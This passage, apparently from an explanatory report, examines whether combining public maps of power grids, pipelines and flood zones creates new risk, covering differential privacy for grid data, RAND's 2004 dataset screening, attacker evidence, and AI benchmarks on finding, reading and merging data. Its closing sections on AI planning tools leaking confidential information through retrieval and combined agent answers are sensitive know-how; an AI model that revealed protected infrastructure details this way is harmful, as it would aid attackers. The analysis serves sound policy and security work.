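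The seven grids are still worth having because they add variety. Most large public synthetic grids come from one family of methods, and nobody yet knows whether an AI model trained on those grids works on grids built another way. Three of the seven are pieces cut from the largest, so they add a bit less variety than seven separate grids would.

*GridForge* (Snodgrass, Overbye and colleagues, 2026) develops the construction method further and tests its first two stages on thirteen regions. The resulting grid could meet demand within every line's limit in 78.81 per cent of scenarios for the upper Midwest, but in only 0.82 per cent for the Tennessee Valley. A planning AI trained on the Tennessee Valley grid at that stage would learn from a network that can almost never meet demand without overloading a line.

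Other shortcuts bring back some of the original risk. The open tool *bayesgrid* (2026) can learn from real data and generate many plausible networks, so whoever releases those networks should check that none of them reproduces part of the real network. Snodgrass and colleagues also list a strategy that reconstructs an approximate model of the real grid from open geographic data. This avoids restricted documents but still produces a combined model of real infrastructure.

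### Differential privacy for a real grid

Some studies depend on how one particular grid behaves. *Differential privacy* lets the grid's owner publish an altered version of the real data, with a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn from it about a single entry. *Differential Privacy for Power Grid Obfuscation* (Fioretto, Mak and Van Hentenryck, 2019) uses this method to disguise the electrical properties of power lines and transformers.

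The definition compares *neighbouring* datasets, which are almost identical. In a medical database, neighbours might differ by one patient. For a grid, Fioretto and colleagues take the list of line conductances, which measure how easily current flows. Two lists are neighbours if they differ in one line's conductance, by no more than a chosen amount α. A randomised procedure *A* is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbours *D* and *D′* and every set of possible outputs *O*,

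Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *O*]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, no output can be more than about 2.7 times as likely under one list as under its neighbour. If α is 0.1, a reader can't tell with any confidence whether a line's conductance is 5.0 or 5.1. The reader may well be able to tell 5 from 10, because the guarantee is weak for differences much larger than α.

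#### Adding the noise

The procedure adds a random number to each conductance. It draws the number from a *Laplace distribution*, in which small values are common and large ones rare:

density at *x* = (1/2λ) × e^(−|*x*|/λ)

The average size of the noise is λ. If the procedure used the data only once, λ would be α/ε. Fioretto and colleagues use the data three times, once for the individual lines and once for each of two sets of averages at each voltage level. They give each use a third of the privacy budget ε, so the noise on each line has λ = 3α/ε. With α = 0.1 and ε = 1, λ is 0.3, and the procedure might publish a conductance of 5 as 4.8 or 5.4.

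#### Repairing the result

Adding noise to grid data can produce a description of a grid that could not operate. On a standard test network with 57 buses, only 61 per cent of the noisy versions could deliver power within their limits at a noise setting of α = 0.01, and none could at α = 0.1 or above. On a 39-bus network, none could even at α = 0.01.

A second step therefore searches for the line values closest to the noisy ones, by the sum of squared differences, that satisfy three requirements:

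1. The equations for alternating-current power flow hold, and voltages, generators and lines stay within their limits.
2. The grid can meet demand at a cost within a fraction β of the real grid's cost.
3. Each line's values stay within a set factor of the noisy averages for its voltage level.

The search doesn't access the real conductances again, so it uses no more of the privacy budget. It does use the real grid's operating cost, which Fioretto and colleagues assume outsiders can already infer from market prices.

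The repaired grids were feasible in every test except one, on a 118-bus network, and each took less than a minute to produce. Fioretto and colleagues report that the obfuscated values differ from the originals by at most 1 per cent when β is set at 1 per cent.

They also simulated attackers who chose which lines to damage. Attackers using the real data needed to hit only a small share of the lines to leave the operator able to restore almost no demand. With the altered data, their success fell towards that of choosing lines at random as α increased.

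That protection shrank when the researchers made the data more realistic by requiring the repaired grid to match the real one's costs at several levels of demand instead of one. Once it had to match at seven or more levels, attackers using the altered data chose up to 90 per cent of the same lines as attackers using the real data. The formal guarantee hadn't changed, but it covers the value of a single line. The attackers needed the overall pattern of power flows, which the repair step is designed to preserve because honest users need it too.

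#### Work since 2025

Wu and Dvorkin (2025), in *Synthesizing Grid Data with Cyber Resilience and Privacy Guarantees*, found a similar weakness in electricity demand data. They calculated how much an attacker could raise the cost of running a grid by falsifying demand readings, and concluded that such attacks are as effective on standard differentially private synthetic data as on the original data. Their figures support this better for small networks than for large ones. On a 5-bus network, falsifying readings by up to 10 per cent raised the cost to $100,000 with either dataset. On a 118-bus network, falsifying them by up to 5 per cent raised the cost by 6.5 per cent with the real data and by 1.8 per cent with the synthetic data. The synthetic figures also measure damage to the synthetic system, so they are only a guide to the effect on the real one.

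They address this by including a simulated attack in the repair step, so that the search favours demand figures from which an attacker would gain nothing. On the 5-bus network, the simulated attack then added no cost, and the normal operating cost was the same as with the standard repair.

Wu and Dvorkin (2026) extend the method to dynamics, or how a grid's frequency moves in the seconds after a disturbance. They add noise to the model's values, apply Kron reduction, and adjust the result to match a public frequency record. Because the noise is added before the reduction, anyone who reverses the reduction recovers only noisy values. On a 30-bus test network with ε = 0.5, the noisy models were off by about 0.012 Hz on average, and the adjustment cut this to about 0.004 Hz. *Differentially Private Synthetic Voltage Phasor Release for Distribution Grids* (2026) applies related ideas to local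 grids. The method feeds synthetic demand into a model of the real grid and publishes the resulting voltages, which obey the physics because the grid model is the true one. The noise in the demand also formally protects the line data.

#### Repeated releases and visible lines

Differential privacy has the clear advantage over coarsening that it quantifies the effect of a second release. The ε values of separate releases of the same data add up. If an owner publishes a fresh version every year with ε = 1, the total reaches 5 after five years, and the limit on the ratio of probabilities rises from about 2.7 to about 148. The owner can predict this and stop, or publish the same noisy version again without adding to the total. Ostrey's grid company and emergency office had no such running total, and even with differential privacy they would need to keep a joint one.

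It has a serious gap for the kind of secret in Ostrey, though, because Fioretto and colleagues publish the layout of the network unchanged. Their method would disguise the conductance of the third line from Mill, but a reader who overlays Ostrey's grid and pipeline maps doesn't need the conductance and would still see the line ending at the compressor. The method would make some attacks harder. In the GridForge paper, Snodgrass and colleagues cite research showing that attackers do better with both the layout and the component values than with either alone.

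Wu and Dvorkin's method for dynamics hides more of the layout. It reduced the 30-bus network to its six generator buses, joined by fifteen artificial lines. In a model of Ostrey reduced the same way, the backup plant would remain, but Mill would disappear because it generates nothing. The reduced model might suit a researcher studying frequency, but the engineer who has to raise Mill's equipment above flood level would still need the original.

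## Does a combined map tell an attacker anything new?

People who disagree about openness also disagree about facts, including how much an attacker gains from a combined map. The gain depends on the *public baseline*, meaning what a capable outsider could already find or observe without the map. Anything more the outsider could learn from the map is its *marginal information gain*.

In Ostrey, the baseline includes the three published maps and the view from the road. Anyone who has those can work out that the hospital depends on Mill, so an overlay adds no fact they couldn't have found themselves. It does save them from having to find the three maps, think to combine them and know why the compressor matters. If the pipeline company had never published its map, the overlay would help an attacker more, because an outsider might not have discovered the dependence at all.

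Even a large gain in information from combining data leads to harm only if the map correctly predicts what would fail and attackers use it. There is a fair amount of evidence about what outsiders can find, some about whether network maps predict failures correctly, and very little about what attackers have used.

### How RAND screened 629 datasets

After September 11, US agencies had to decide quickly, with little high-level guidance, which geographic data to take off the web. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies maps and imagery to the US military and intelligence services, asked the research organisation RAND how much such data would help someone planning an attack. The resulting study, *Mapping the Risks* (2004), is valuable mainly for the counts its researchers made.

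One group of analysts worked through hypothetical attacks to identify what an attacker would need to know. Another group searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes, offices and initiatives that published geographic information. From these, the group picked 629 datasets that looked most likely to contain sensitive details about important sites, then narrowed the list.

| Test | Datasets that passed | Share of the 629 |
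|---|---|---|
| Looked relevant to mapping specialists at first glance | 493 | 78.4% |
| Potentially useful to an attacker, according to targeting specialists | 36 | 5.7% |
| Potentially useful and also hard to find elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |

None of the 629 was essential, meaning that an attacker could not go ahead without it.

The number of flagged datasets fell by far the most when targeting specialists considered what an attacker would do with each one. Mapping specialists had flagged nearly fourteen times as many datasets at first glance as remained after this review. An official who labels a map sensitive because it shows a dam is making the same sort of first-glance judgment.

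The researchers looked at more than 300 sources outside the federal government to see what information they made available. One federal website gave the location of an oil platform off California, the water depth and a photograph. The researchers found the same details on nautical charts and on county and state websites, and a scuba-diving magazine also had a picture of the platform.

By the time of the study, agencies had withdrawn the four remaining datasets or put them behind passwords, so the team could not examine two of them. Agencies had also restricted 35 other datasets in the sample. None of those 35 received even a medium rating for significance, and RAND suggested that the agencies reconsider those restrictions.

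The ratings are one team's judgments, and RAND calls them rough estimates. The shares would probably be lower for federal data as a whole, because the team chose datasets that looked sensitive.

RAND attributes the low numbers partly to what attackers need at different stages. Information for choosing and locating a target is abundant, so hiding one source rarely helps. Detailed, current information about the inside of a site is scarce, and little of it comes from maps. RAND also expected attackers to settle for a "good enough" plan and to change the target or method if they lacked a piece of information. It concluded that hiding information probably makes little difference by itself, although it can support physical protection.

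### What the screening could not detect

RAND explicitly left out new sensitive information that someone might create by combining data from different sources. The 0.6 per cent figure is therefore an estimate of the share of datasets that are risky on their own, and we can learn almost nothing from it about aggregation risk.

Ostrey's three maps would probably all have failed RAND's tests, and nobody would have asked the targeting specialists about the overlay. Asking them about every combination would also have been a huge job, since 629 datasets make 197,506 possible pairs and many more groups of three.

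Parts of the study suggest that combinations of data deserve attention. RAND's view was that hiding locations achieves little, with one important exception for data that reveals a weakness that is not obvious or widely known, such as a choke point in a major power grid. The hospital's dependence on Mill is a small-scale weakness of that kind.

About 40 per cent of the 70 datasets with at least low significance were also analytic tools, which let users compare sites and often combined several kinds of information. The US housing department's E-MAPS, for example, joined census data to records of toxic releases. RAND gave E-MAPS a low rating because its information was general and easy to find elsewhere. RAND thought people could reproduce most of these analytic tools with simple analyses of other sources, and it saw no compelling evidence that attackers look for the best possible target.

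RAND did not rule out that an attacker could combine separate pieces of information into something more valuable. It asked anyone worried about this to identify the pieces and explain how an attacker would use them. Ashby and colleagues ask something similar of anyone writing a rule on collections.

The study is also more than twenty years old. Someone who repeated it today would find many more alternative sources, so even fewer datasets might be unique, but people also have more sources to combine.

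### One student's map of the fibre network

Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University, had already tried the kind of combination that RAND left out. He mapped American business and industry together with the fibre-optic cables that connect them. All the information came from public websites, as Fox News' *Student Demonstrates That Some Information Is Too Much* reported. Some security experts thought the work should be classified or burned.

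The Department of Homeland Security did not want him to publish his data. Its spokesman, Gordon Johndroe, told CNN (2003) that the danger arose when someone put all the information "together into one report". This is the mosaic argument, since he located the risk in the compilation. But officials also acted on some of the individual sources, and CNN reported that some of the information had since been removed for security reasons.

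Gorman completed his doctorate in 2004. *On the Map*, an article in the university's magazine, *Mason Spirit*, notes that none of his information was classified. He recalled that after September 11 there was a strong belief that hiding or classifying data would bring security, and said the issues had not gone away.

Gorman's work shows that an outsider with no special access could make a national map of an important network, including some of what depended on it. This doesn't mean the map was easy to make, since Gorman had the training and time of a doctoral researcher. Most people who might want to damage a cable have neither, so a finished map could help them a lot even though every source was public.

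The alarm in Washington suggests that the compilation was new to officials, since they would have had little reason to worry about one more map if they had thought such maps were common. But people can be alarmed by a map without knowing whether it is accurate or useful to an attacker. Even mapping specialists at RAND were wary of hundreds of datasets that turned out, on closer examination, not to warrant concern.

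### Chemical accidents and the changing official view

US officials have assessed the risk of one large data collection several times and reached different conclusions. The federal Risk Management Program requires plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals to plan for accidents. The plans include scenarios that estimate how far a release could spread and how many people it could affect.

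In the late 1990s, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered putting the scenarios online. Congress told the government to assess the danger first, and the Department of Justice (2000) concluded that posting them on the internet would increase the risk of an attack. Under the rule that followed, people could read the scenarios on paper in federal reading rooms. Each person could see scenarios for up to ten plants a month anywhere in the country, plus those for plants that could affect where they lived or worked.

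The government was therefore willing to let people read about individual plants, especially nearby ones, but made it slow to compare plants across the country. This is another numerical limit on a collection, like the US Army's five-record rule. It is better designed than most because a resident mainly needs to know about one or two plants, whereas someone looking for the worst possible accident would want to compare them all.

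In March 2024, the EPA put a tool online that let people search basic information about the plants, including their locations, but the scenarios stayed in the reading rooms. A new safety rule that year was also meant to give more information to people who lived, worked or spent significant time within six miles of a plant.

*The Future of EPA's Risk Management Program May Be Found in History* (2025), a note by the law firm Jones Day, predicted that the tool would not last. It quoted the first Trump administration's 2019 warning that such information "could assist terrorists in selecting targets". EPA head Lee Zeldin said in 2025 that the Biden administration had ignored the advice of national security experts.

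The EPA took the tool down in April 2025 after chemical industry lobbyists asked it to, according to Jacobin's *Trump's EPA Has Made It Harder to Track Toxic Chemical Plants* (2025). Campaigners objected that the information could save lives, and the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters' *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025) asked the EPA to restore the tool.

Environmental data groups also replaced what was removed. Before the removal, the Society of Environmental Journalists had reported that they already had a working substitute. According to Environmental Protection Network's *Public Resource*, the coalition later added the regulated plants to its own map of chemical incidents, which shows how close they are to schools and hospitals. Anyone who finds that map can still see roughly where the plants are and link them to other places that matter. Meanwhile, the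 Society of Environmental Journalists noted in 2026 that the EPA had moved to undo most of the 2024 safety rule, part of a programme covering more than 12,500 plants.

Officials in 2000, 2019 and 2025 all based their warnings on what an attacker could do with the data. In the warnings quoted here, none of them cited an attacker who had used it. Such warnings can still be correct, and waiting for a disaster before acting on them would be foolish. But the EPA opened the tool and closed it within fourteen months, while the plants and their locations stayed much the same. The change of administration explains the reversal better than any new evidence about attackers.

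### A map can be wrong about what fails

Finding every component of a network is not enough for an attacker or planner to know what happens when one breaks. In some well-known studies of power grids, researchers have tried to predict this mainly from how the components are connected.

In *Cascade-Based Attack Vulnerability on the US Power Grid* (2009), Jian-Wei Wang and Li-Li Rong of Dalian University of Technology in China modelled the western US grid as points joined by lines. They had no measurements of the power at each point, so they estimated each point's load from the pattern of connections and assumed its capacity was proportional to that load. When a point failed in the simulation, its neighbours took over its load, and any neighbour pushed beyond its capacity also failed. Under some assumptions, the points that mattered most were not the ones people would expect.

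The paper drew attention in March 2010, when a witness told a US congressional committee that Chinese researchers had studied how to attack the American grid. Wang told *The New York Times* that he wanted to help protect networks. The witness and those who repeated the warning assumed that the model could be used to learn something reliable about the real grid.

Paul Hines, Eduardo Cotilla-Sanchez and Seth Blumsack examined that assumption in *Do Topological Models Provide Good Information About Electricity Infrastructure Vulnerability?* (2010). They simulated random failures and deliberate attacks on 40 areas of the eastern US grid and on a standard test network, and measured the damage in three ways. Two measures used only the shape of the network. They were how far apart its points became and how many generators each point could still reach. The third was the size of the blackout, which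 they calculated with a model of power flows and cascading failures.

Deliberate attacks did more damage than random failures by every measure, but which kind of attack was worst depended on the measure. In individual simulations, the measures based on the grid's shape were only mildly correlated with the size of the blackout. Hines and colleagues concluded that judging a grid's vulnerability from its shape alone can be misleading.

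Part of the reason is that electricity divides among all the available routes according to their electrical properties, rather than following the shortest one. A line's position on a map therefore does not reliably show how much power it carries or how close it is to its limit.

The effect of a line failure also depends on spare capacity, which can change while the map stays the same. Suppose three identical lines, each able to carry 50 MW, supply a town. When the town uses 90 MW, losing one line leaves the other two carrying 45 MW each, and the supply is unaffected. When the town uses 110 MW, the same loss leaves them carrying 55 MW each, which exceeds their capacity and may cause a blackout.

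Whether an overload blacks out the town depends on the protection settings, which tell automatic switches when to disconnect equipment to prevent damage. If the switches allow a 10 per cent overload for half an hour, the operators have time to reduce demand or bring in power from elsewhere. If they disconnect a line as soon as it exceeds 50 MW, the last line has to carry all 110 MW and disconnects too, and the town loses power. Grid companies rarely have reason to put these settings on a public map.

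The two papers contradict each other less directly than their history suggests. Wang and Rong showed how failures spread under simple assumptions. Hines and colleagues showed that predictions based on a grid's shape are a poor guide to those of a more realistic model. The blackout figures from Hines and colleagues also came from a simulation, which might miss ways a real operator can step in.

### What the error means for Ostrey

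According to the overlay of Ostrey, Mill feeds a compressor, the compressor feeds a gas plant, and the plant backs up the hospital. This claim is simpler than a cascade model's prediction because a reader can follow the chain without calculating how power divides among hundreds of lines. A combined map is therefore probably more trustworthy for direct dependencies than for cascades across a region.

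A conclusion drawn from the overlay can still be wrong. The compressor might have its own generator, the pipe might hold enough gas for a day, or the grid company might be able to switch the hospital's lines to another substation within minutes. None of these facts is on the three maps, so the overlay provides a good lead that somebody has to check.

A planner can check a suspected weak point more easily than an attacker can. The planner can call the grid company, but an outsider who asks how long the hospital could last without Mill is likely to attract attention. Gaps in a public map therefore give some protection, which is lost when a model includes real power flows, spare capacity and protection settings. So adding restricted engineering data to a combined model may help an attacker much more than adding another public layer would.

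Errors in the map give limited protection, because an attacker can act on a mistaken prediction and still do serious damage. In simulations by Hines and colleagues, even crudely chosen attacks did more damage than random failures. A planner who trusts the same mistaken map may spend millions strengthening the wrong substation.

### What attackers have used

BDEW said the damaged sites in Berlin could be found openly online, but that doesn't establish that the attackers found them that way. heise online reported only a suspicion that they had used public site plans. The Bundesregierung's answers to parliament about the September 2025 attack did not explain how the attackers had chosen the pylons. It declined to discuss the investigation, which belongs to the Berlin authorities.

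Pylons and a cable bridge are also easy to see from the ground. Even if investigators found a downloaded map on a suspect's laptop, the suspect might have picked the same place after walking past it.

A US case is firmer evidence that some plotters use open maps. In February 2023, federal prosecutors charged Brandon Russell and Sarah Clendaniel with conspiring to attack electricity substations around Baltimore. According to the Justice Department, Russell had posted links to open-source infrastructure maps that showed substations. Clendaniel pleaded guilty in 2024, and a jury convicted Russell in 2025.

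This case shows that at least some attackers use public infrastructure data. It is weaker evidence about combined maps, because the maps described in the charges gave the locations of substations, which people can also find by looking. Russell also predicted that the damage would cascade through the grid, but he could not have checked that with a map of locations, and the authorities stopped the plot before the prediction was tested.

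### The German court admission

German campaigners often cite a court case as evidence on the other side. The Interior Ministry had given two reasons for limiting the freedom of information act, a threat to security and a huge administrative burden. FragDenStaat (2026) announced in October that the ministry had been forced to admit in court that it had no evidence for either.

The admission is real but narrower than it sounds. Arne Semsrott, FragDenStaat's editor-in-chief, had asked Berlin's administrative court for an urgent order to make the ministry answer his questions. The ministry told the court in August that it had nothing to add to its July email to him. Both sides then treated the dispute as settled, and on October 2 the judges decided only who should pay the costs.

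Faktenfackel's *IFG-Abschaffung* (2026) fact-checks the announcement and rates it true, but explains that the government had to pay because it answered only during the proceedings. The judges did not examine whether requests under the act had ever endangered anyone. The exact wording of the ministry's answers is unpublished, and the main source for them is FragDenStaat, which is also a party to the case through Semsrott.

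Other answers support the same conclusion, however. After the government's spokesman, Stefan Kornelius, defended the plan on security grounds in July, the magazine *Stern* asked the ministries for examples. Their answers did not back up the claim, according to n-tv's *Ministerien-Antworten bringen Regierungssprecher in Bedrängnis* (2026). Faktenfackel adds that the Interior Ministry knew of no cases, that the foreign, development and justice ministries answered similarly, and that others kept no statistics or declined to discuss individual cases. In September, Green members of parliament complained in a motion, *Informationsfreiheit stärken statt beschneiden* (Lenhard, von Notz and colleagues, 2026), that written questions to the government had produced no evidence either.

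FragDenStaat says that members of the government described information requests as a way to prepare attacks, but Faktenfackel could not find a named speaker or a date for such a statement. In its July decision, the coalition referred more generally to a "complex threat situation" and the special need to protect critical infrastructure.

### Why missing evidence proves little

The court admission doesn't contradict BDEW's statement about Berlin, because the ministry was answering questions about files released on request, while BDEW was talking about material anyone could find online.

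Even for information requests, a lack of known cases is useful evidence only if someone would probably have noticed one. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that some attacker has used files released under the act, then learns that the ministries know of no such case. That estimate should fall to about 47 per cent if the ministries would hear of a case only one time in ten, and to about 9 per cent if they would hear of it nine times in ten.

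The ministries' chance of noticing is probably closer to the lower figure. A person who receives a document can publish it or pass it on, and someone who downloads a map from an open website does not have to give a name. An attacker has no reason to list sources in a letter claiming responsibility. Several ministries also keep no statistics, so they would struggle to report a pattern if there were one.

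The lack of known cases is not evidence that combined maps are dangerous. If officials assumed that they had failed to detect such cases, no amount of harmless experience could count in favour of openness. Pozen found the same difficulty with mosaic claims in American courts. Because past attacks provide so little evidence, an official who wants to restrict a map has to show what it reveals and why that would be hard to find another way.

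A single confirmed case would not settle the matter either, because it would show that an attacker had used a map, not that the attacker had depended on it, as the argument for restriction requires. RAND's analysts expected attackers to replace missing information by visiting the site, choosing another target or changing their method. In Ostrey, it would be strong evidence for restriction if a saboteur had relied on the overlay to single out Mill, but very weak evidence if the saboteur had used the grid map for directions to a substation that everyone knows about.

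Criminal investigations could provide better information than either side has now. Seized phones, search histories and testimony can sometimes show what a suspect looked at, in what order, and whether it changed their plan. If the German police figures on offences against energy facilities also recorded how suspects found their targets, the government could publish yearly totals without naming any site.

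## Does AI make combining the data easier, and can the AI system leak it?

The public baseline rises whenever public data gets easier to combine. Sean Gorman mapped the American fibre network from public websites, but it took the time and training of a doctoral researcher. BDEW argues that AI can now combine such sources automatically, though it offers no measurements.

Researchers have measured most of the steps separately, on tasks other than finding a dependency like Ostrey's. Their results show which steps AI has made easier, but not how long the whole job now takes.

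### Finding the datasets

Most of the tests use *AI agents*, language models that work through a task in many steps and can run searches and other software. Chen, Alrashed and colleagues (2026), in *Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?*, gave two agents the same 58 short search phrases on subjects such as economics and public health. One agent searched the open web, and the other searched 90 million dataset descriptions that publishers had written in a standard machine-readable form.

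| | Open web | Standard descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Searches answered | 56 | 40 |
| Datasets returned | 164 | 112 |
| Results with machine-readable data | 48.7% | 71.4% |
| Results that were relevant, machine-readable and properly documented | 28.0% | 46.4% |

When the open-web agent failed, it often returned a data portal's front page or an article about the data instead of the data itself. A person can usually get from there to the data in a few clicks, so these failures matter less when AI is helping a person than when it works fully automatically. Both agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model that newer models have surpassed.

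*PublicAgent* (2025), which describes an agent that searches portals such as data.gov, also found that inconsistent dataset descriptions were an obstacle. A government that documents its datasets well therefore makes them easier for anyone's software to find.

Access controls still work, because a better search tool doesn't give a solar developer an account on HIFLD Secure. Chen and colleagues suggest that an agent should stop at a login page or paywall and ask a person for credentials or payment.

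### Reading drawings

A weak point shown only on the twenty-seventh sheet of a scanned permit application used to be fairly safe, because few people would read that far. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI reads such material, using real bridge and tunnel drawings. Each question had six options, up to four of them correct, so a random guess would succeed about once in 56 tries.

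OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 93.3 per cent of the questions about single sheets. It did just as well, at 94.5 per cent, when it had to find the right pages in a set of about thirty. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 72.2 and 69.4 per cent. The best open model, which anyone can download and run, scored about 60 per cent on both.

AI models are worse at reading the links in a diagram than the components. In *Knossos and Ariadne*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models to list every component and link in invented diagrams, including circuits and route maps. GPT-5.6 scored 96.8 per cent on components but 81.1 per cent on links. A small open model that the researchers had trained on 18,000 similar diagrams scored 91.6 per cent on links.

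Ostrey's secret is a chain of three links between Mill and the hospital. If a model reads each link correctly 81 per cent of the time, it gets the whole chain right about 0.81³ = 53 per cent of the time. At 92 per cent per link, that rises to 78 per cent. (This treats the scores as probabilities and the mistakes as independent, which is only roughly true.)

An AI model can infer some connections between pieces of equipment without seeing them drawn. Zhu, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs*, worked with piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show how the equipment in an industrial plant is connected. One model read the equipment labels. A second model, without the drawing, inferred the connections from the list of labels, a short description of the process and a document of general engineering rules. It recovered 80.6 per cent of the connections for one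 of the two plants and 74.1 per cent for the other. Without the engineering knowledge, it recovered only 50.2 and 37.8 per cent.

Database researchers would call this inference, and it uses the kind of outside knowledge that Denning's closed-world assumption left out. An owner who blacks out the lines on a diagram but leaves the labels may hide less than expected. However, the study covered only two diagrams, both with consistent labels. A diagram of a plant whose equipment was named haphazardly would probably be harder to reconstruct.

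### Matching records of the same thing

The best measurements of record matching come from lists of people and companies under sanctions. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programs could identify whether two records described the same thing, using 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources. On a measure that penalises both missed and false matches, an older rule-based program scored 91.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 99.0 per cent. An open model small enough for an organisation to run on its own computers scored 98.2 per cent. These scores overstate performance a little, since a program that always answered "yes" would score 87.0 per cent.

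The older program tended to match too many records. It rated two men on a Pakistani list as almost certainly the same person because they shared a name and a country, although their identity numbers and fathers' names differed. An infrastructure program could make the same mistake with two different substations called Mill.

Physical assets are easier to match in one way, because they have fixed coordinates. But one map may show a compressor as a point and another as the outline of the whole site. Older methods for merging map databases had a related weakness, as they concentrated on lines such as roads and struggled with other shapes. *KRAFT* (2025), a machine-learning method for merging two map databases, outperformed them by also comparing how each object relates to its neighbours.

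### Joining the maps and filling the gaps

Google's Geospatial Reasoning Agent is the closest of these systems to a planning AI. It finds datasets, overlays them and answers questions in plain language. Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026), in *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent*, tested it on open-ended problems in fields such as flood risk and site selection. Three experts independently wrote a method for solving each problem, and an AI judge scored the agent's work against their merged methods. They also ran the same language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, with less help.

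| What the model could use | Open-ended problems (score out of 100) | Questions with one right answer (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own knowledge | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| Web search, map search and offline calculation | 3.3 | 40.0 |
| Google's geographic tools and data | 52.2 | 86.0 |
| The same tools, plus a planning stage and guidance | 62.7 | 85.9 |

Most of the improvement came from the tools and data, which suggests that an outsider with an ordinary chatbot is far behind an organisation with a good mapping system. But the second row understates what a capable outsider could do, because the researchers cut that version's programming environment off from the internet. An agent that could write a program to download a public map would presumably score higher.

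When the ideal data is missing, the full agent can substitute the closest defensible measurement and report the substitution. If Ostrey's flood agency withdrew its map, for example, an agent might estimate from ground heights that Mill is likely to flood. Withholding one layer therefore protects less when a reasonable substitute exists. A substitute for the third power line would be much harder to find, because ground heights and population figures don't show where an underground cable ends.

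Slonim and colleagues also removed problems that were clearly unsolvable, for example because the data was proprietary or unavailable. Problems that need restricted infrastructure data would often be removed for this reason, so the scores measure how well AI works with data it can get.

Scores were much lower on a stricter test, *GISAgentBench* (Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which used 349 tasks from a forum where professional map analysts ask for help. An agent succeeded only if its output file matched the correct one within a small tolerance. The best agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, fully solved 32.7 per cent of the tasks. The most common error was leaving out a necessary step. An agent can also overlook a mismatch between two maps' coordinate systems, which triggers no error message but makes every distance it then calculates wrong. In Ostrey, that mistake could place the compressor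 a few fields away from the end of the third line and hide the link.

Those runs date from July 2026 and left out stronger models, so newer agents would probably do better. The researchers used one of the excluded models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to write the reference solutions, which experts then checked. *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, scored 61.7 per cent on 103 environmental mapping tasks, so the type of task and the scoring also make a large difference.

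The low strict scores may understate the risk. Most failed runs in the forum tasks still produced part of the right answer, and the best agent's outputs scored 66 per cent for closeness. A rough answer may be enough for someone looking for a lead, even though a planner about to spend millions on a new line needs an exact one.

### What identifying people shows about cost

The clearest evidence that AI makes inference cheaper concerns personal data. In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer people's private attributes from what they had written online. They observed that the models could threaten privacy without outperforming a skilled investigator, because they could do the same work at a much lower cost.

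In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn. With the direct identifiers removed, the agent named 226 users correctly (67 per cent) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and replaced what could be hours of work for a human investigator.

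In a separate experiment, the researchers linked Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles in bulk. When they allowed only 1 per cent of the program's guesses to be wrong, it found 45.1 per cent of the matches, compared with 0.1 per cent for an older method without language models. Most of the gain came from having a model reason about a shortlist of candidates, since the search step alone found only 4.4 per cent.

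Lermen and colleagues conclude that "practical obscurity" no longer protects people who write under pseudonyms. The Supreme Court used that term for the privacy people have when their criminal records are scattered.

The lower cost probably carries over to infrastructure, because joining maps is also mostly searching, comparing and checking. The success rate carries over less well. Everyone in the Hacker News test had a public profile and had been open enough about their identity to link to it, but the fact that completes a chain of dependencies may not be public. An agent can also check a name against a person's career, city and interests, but no public page confirms how long Ostrey's hospital could last without Mill.

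The evidence therefore supports a limited version of BDEW's claim. AI has made public information much easier to use, particularly text and drawings that were tedious to read. It helps much less when the missing fact is behind a login or was never recorded.

### Labels and permissions inside the tool

If Ostrey's companies kept their detailed maps confidential but put them into a shared planning AI, the tool could leak information that no outsider could otherwise find.

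An AI tool's answer can lose the confidentiality labels of its sources. For example, an engineer asks what would happen if Mill failed, and the tool replies that the hospital would lose power. The engineer pastes that sentence into a public planning application. The detailed maps were confidential, but the sentence has no marking. The PCII rules require an analyst to mark every paraphrase of protected material, and language models routinely produce paraphrases.

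The usual safeguard is to record which sources contributed to each answer and give the answer the strictest label among them. This depends on an accurate record, and it can label so many harmless answers confidential that people start ignoring the labels. It also doesn't prevent aggregation risk. If every source is public, the answer is labelled public even if the combination is sensitive, so someone has to write a separate rule for the combination.

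Labels can also disappear when AI redraws a document. Engineers sort the lines in a drawing file into named layers, which a printed page doesn't show. Zheng and colleagues found that when GPT-6 Astra rebuilt printed pages as files, only 62 per cent of the points it had placed correctly were on the right layer. If a company marked a whole layer as restricted, a redrawn copy could put some of that layer's lines on unrestricted layers.

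The tool's search can also leak data. A planning AI commonly searches a set of documents and gives the most relevant passages to the language model. If every search runs under one account with broad access, an intern's question can retrieve passages that only the chief engineer is allowed to read.

An AI planning tool should check the user's permissions before it searches, so that forbidden text never reaches the model. Telling the model not to reveal some of what it reads is weaker, because the protection depends on the model's judgement every time. Even a correct permission check can rely on an outdated staff list, or miss a copy of a document that somebody saved under a different name. It also doesn't stop the tool from overlaying the grid and pipeline maps for a user who may read both but shouldn't have the overlay.

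### Questions that add up

A series of harmless questions can reveal a protected fact, as when someone in the secure environment asks about different groups of substations. The problem is harder when several AI agents each hold part of the data. The pipeline company's agent might give a caller the compressor's meter number, and the grid company's agent might identify the substation that supplies that meter. Each answer is ordinary, and neither agent has access to the other's, but together they reveal which substation supplies the compressor.

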